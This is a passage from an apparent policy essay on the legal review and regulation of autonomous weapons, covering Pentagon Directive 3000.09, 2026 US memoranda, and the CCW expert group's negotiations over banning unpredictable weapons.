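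The sensible response is a conditional review, which finds the weapon lawful within stated limits and leaves other uses unapproved. This is difficult because reviewers traditionally assess the weapon and commanders assess each attack, but with an autonomous weapon, engineers make part of the decision about an attack months earlier, when they write the target profile. The reviewer may assume that commanders will choose safe places to use the weapon, while commanders assume that the review has shown it can tell trucks apart. Written limits reduce this risk if they include the checks a commander should make before each launch.

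Reviewers also need technical evidence that few lawyers can assess alone. They have to decide when an update creates a new weapon, and the article does not define "new weapon". Outsiders can seldom tell how well the reviewers did their work, since each state reviews its own weapons and has no duty to publish the result.

It may even be unclear which components count as part of the weapon. The UN's expert group (the CCW GGE on LAWS) agreed in September 2026 to characterise an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the new wording could cover a loose network in which one sensor finds a target, another confirms it and any of several launchers fires. The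 combination might change from one attack to the next. Sensors that are not weapons might then need an Article 36 review just because they could contribute to an attack. Sari finds it unclear whether states intended this. The group's chair said the new wording meant the same as the old.

### What the Pentagon requires

The United States has published unusually detailed rules for these decisions. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous testing of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons within its scope, regardless of how a service buys them. Tests must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and testers must analyse any unexpected emergent behaviour.

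The directive sets no maximum rate of error. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk. That is reasonable, because a weapon could reach the lowest risk only by never attacking. But the definition leaves the approvers to decide what is acceptable. The directive makes a senior research official responsible for work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability but contains none itself.

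Its best-known standard is that a weapon's design must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. According to Just Security, the phrase has no formal or agreed definition, and American diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. A fixed rule that a person must approve every shot would make automatic missile defence impossible. But it is hard to show that a weapon fails such a flexible standard. Reviewers can make it more specific by asking which decisions a person makes about each attack, with what information, and how long beforehand.

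Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. Before fielding, the officials must verify seven points, including the training, tests, controls and legal review. Each point could serve as a claim in an assurance case, although the directive doesn't require one.

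Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and target only equipment;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, again against equipment only;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force (such as jamming) against equipment.

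The exemptions do not remove the duties to test and to carry out a legal review. Landmines are outside the directive altogether.

The exemption for defensive weapons makes sense for a ship's gun, but it would probably also cover the Patriot system. "Equipment" here includes crewed aircraft, and Patriot batteries shot down two friendly ones in 2003. The required supervision is also weakest against sudden and massed attacks, when a crew has the least time to intervene.

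The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends partly on how a service intends to use them. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone that the American company Anduril markets with an operator "on the loop". The drone can apparently carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. If only a setting or a procedure keeps such a weapon semi-autonomous, a unit under pressure could change it in minutes. The directive forbids commanders to do so without approval. An inspector should check whether the software enforces that rule or whether it is only written in the manual.

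In urgent cases, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review. The waiver covers only that review and its checks, so the separate duties to test the weapon and assess its legality still apply.

### Whether the directive has changed

The 2023 version may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, required the Pentagon to issue an updated directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. By early December, no public report of an update had appeared. The Pentagon may have issued one quietly, but the January 2023 version, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed as the latest in March, still appears to be the most recent public one.

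The memorandum could support either a stricter or a looser directive. It orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to AI, and officials could treat the senior review as one. But it requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable, and it defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. Few learned recognisers could meet that standard. It also tells agencies to ensure that no supplier can materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval, which would help reviewers confirm that units are using the version they approved.

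Military doctrine is changing out of public view. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the April 2026 targeting doctrine describes future AI that starts actions while people monitor it. It also reports that the doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI but does not supply them. The public can now read only the 2018 edition. Approvers must verify that a weapon's doctrine is adequate, but outsiders cannot check their conclusion.

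### Faster approvals and the cost of delay

On 28 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the approval of weapons against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists its main points:

- lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the required information;
- a service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk;
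- approvers must make use of test results and clearances from other parts of the government;
- when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials should issue interim or time-limited approvals.

Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that Hegseth reissued the memorandum in November.

The process sensibly gives every obstacle to approval a named owner and a deadline, and requires anyone who rejects a request to sign an explanation. The phrase "the same system and use" is also sound if reviewers read it strictly. A gun defending a desert base would face different traffic beside a civilian airport, so the second use should need its own review, but a hurried official may treat the two uses as the same. Whether the 10-day limit is sound depends on what counts as required information. If the list leaves out recognition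 trials in local conditions, lawyers can meet the deadline without seeing the evidence that matters most.

The memorandum also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Some defence analysts make the same argument about autonomous weapons in general. In 2021 Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said that such weapons might make fewer mistakes than people, and that exploring this possibility was a moral imperative.

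An invented example shows when the argument holds. Suppose drones kill one soldier at a base every two weeks on average, and an automatic gun would prevent half of those deaths. Eight more weeks of testing would then mean 8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2 deaths that the gun could have prevented. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden fault that would make the gun shoot down a helicopter with 12 people on board, and that the tests would find it. Using the gun at once would then cause 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 deaths on average, so the commander should not wait. If the chance of the fault is 20 per cent, the average is 2.4 deaths, and waiting is better. Nobody knows before the tests which probability is closer to the truth.

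A better choice than either may be for the crew to switch the gun to automatic only when no friendly aircraft is nearby. If this is possible 90 per cent of the time, they keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the danger. An interim approval with tight limits on automatic use would allow this. The case for early use is weaker for a weapon that searches for and attacks launchers near a town. Its mistakes would kill civilians who gain nothing from its early use, and the commander may have other ways to attack the launcher.

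Meanwhile, the Pentagon has fewer people to check the evidence. In a May 2025 memorandum, Hegseth called some functions of its operational test office redundant. He ordered the office's staff cut to 46, about half the previous number, and ended its contractor support. Yet under Directive 3000.09, this office sets standards for realistic tests, judges whether the weapons it oversees have met them, and decides what data programmes must collect after fielding. Faster approvals and a smaller test office might each be manageable, but together they make it more likely that an interim approval becomes permanent before anyone has examined the missing evidence.

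A new organisation may take over some of the testing. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon on 30 September to plan for an autonomous warfare command by October 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed a similar command, with its own budget and authority over operational tests, in section 917 of its annual defence bill. In the autumn, only the Senate committee's bill contained this provision, and it was uncertain whether it would become law. The provision does not appear to set a standard for approving weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that planning continued in December.

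If a command that needs a weapon soon also tests it, the testers have less reason to look hard for failures. Their closeness to real operations could make the trials more realistic, but testers who do not answer to that command would still need to check the results.

### What states want from international rules

National rules bind only the state that makes them. Since 2021, the ICRC has urged states to adopt a treaty prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wants the treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict all other autonomous weapons.

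The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording that would ban any autonomous weapon whose target profile represents a person, or that is triggered by a person's presence. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not seriously risk breaking the law, since it might attack someone who was wounded or surrendering. The ICRC also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire these weapons.

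Many states share at least part of this position. Anews reported that in October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

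Russia is among the states that resist binding rules on autonomous weapons. At a preparatory meeting in September, it said that existing law fully applies to these weapons and that nobody had made a convincing case for more restrictions, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia sees autonomous weapons as a way to reduce the harm of war. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide how to exercise it.

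The United States prefers national guidelines to binding international rules and sought flexibility on human judgment, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The United States has argued in the UN talks since at least 2018 that autonomous functions can protect civilians by making attacks more precise. NSPM-11 adds that rivals are developing such systems with little regard for human oversight.

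Türkiye also opposes a binding instrument. In another United Nations transcript, its delegate said that references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct control of a weapon. China was less definite in September, saying it hoped for a mandate that every party could accept.

Russia is right that existing law already prohibits indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. Austria replied at the same meeting that, without common rules, states will interpret the law in many different ways, which could undermine it. The two states therefore disagree about how much freedom each state should have to decide that its own weapon is predictable enough. The claim that autonomous weapons protect civilians is plausible for some uses, but no government has published a fair comparison of their error rates with those of soldiers doing the same task.

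Compliance with a binding rule would also be hard to verify, because a software change can turn a supervised weapon into an unsupervised one without changing how it looks. This weakens the case for a treaty but doesn't defeat it, since states accept binding rules on artillery even though inspectors cannot watch every strike. A rule that required logs and records of approval would at least give investigators something to examine after a wrong strike.

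### What the expert group agreed

The expert group adopted its non-binding report by consensus in early September 2026, after three years of work. The July draft had been fairly specific about prediction. According to the ICRC's paper, it prohibited the use of autonomous weapons if users could not anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the law requires. It also required the functions that identify, select and attack targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, and called for tests in realistic and varied environments.

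According to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, states removed all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability from the final version, and the United States and Russia were among those that insisted on weakening the text. The final version still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, and still restricts weapons that cannot comply. In the September transcript, the group's chair said that the risk-reduction measures rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

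That last requirement, that people can understand a weapon's effects "in different circumstances", is close to what the ICRC calls predictability in the broad sense. But the July draft doesn't explicitly require a weapon's functions to be predictable and reliable, so a state can more easily claim to have met the standard with little test evidence. The draft also left out two of the ICRC's requests: the ban on targeting people, and a rule limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, which had appeared in a December 2025 draft.

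### The conference of November 2026

The parties to the convention met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with this text. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign organisations asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, but their proposal failed.

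The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker agreement. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed only to develop an instrument. The expert group has two years to develop it and will also recommend what legal force it should have. It could become a binding protocol or a political declaration. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument remained open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and campaigners called the mandate watered down.

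Both reactions are reasonable. For the first time, the parties have agreed to produce an instrument instead of only discussing what one might contain. But the convention works by consensus, so any party that objects to binding rules in 2026 can still block them in 2028.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate elsewhere, as states did for the bans on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither. The landmine treaty still led many other states to destroy their stocks, but in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave it because of the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons that the main military powers did not join could probably change its members' behaviour in peacetime, but their commitment might weaken if a neighbour acquired the weapons they had given up.

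### What "unpredictable" could mean in a law

If the drafters return to a ban on unpredictable weapons, they will need a test to decide which weapons count as unpredictable. The table applies four possible tests to the warship's gun and to the launcher-hunting weapon near the town, which has its original false-match rate of 1 per cent.

| The law prohibits a weapon if | Warship's gun | Launcher search near the town |
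|---|---|---|
| Its user cannot name the exact target, time and place beforehand | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| It mistakes more than 1 civilian object in 1,000 for a target | Permitted | Prohibited |
| Its user cannot anticipate and limit the effects of an attack | Permitted | Prohibited, though the same weapon might pass in a desert |
| Its target profile covers anything that is not military by nature | Permitted | Permitted |

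The first test would prohibit every autonomous weapon, including missile defences that most states regard as lawful. Few governments would accept it.

A maximum error rate does not account for how many civilian objects a weapon examines. A weapon that just meets a limit of 1 in 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false match if it examines 1,000 civilian trucks. A limit on the risk of each mission would correct this, but an army could divide one long search into ten short ones and meet the limit each time. Any such figure also depends on who measures it and in what conditions, and states keep these results secret.

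The fourth test comes from the ICRC's proposal on military objects. It is the easiest to apply because a lawyer can do so by reading the target profile. It permits the launcher search because a missile launcher is military by nature, even though the weapon would probably attack a civilian truck. The ICRC wants this rule in addition to a ban on unpredictable weapons, and the table shows why the rule could not replace the ban.

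The third test, from the July draft, fits the problem best because it covers the place and the user as well as the weapon. But two governments could apply it to the same weapon and disagree in good faith. Drafters could make such disagreements less likely by requiring users to have, before launch, a written envelope, a recent estimate of the civilian objects inside it, and test results from similar conditions. The law would then treat a weapon as unpredictable if its user lacked any of these. Careless states could still produce poor evidence, but after a wrong strike, investigators could check whether the records existed and matched the mission without first agreeing on an acceptable rate of error.
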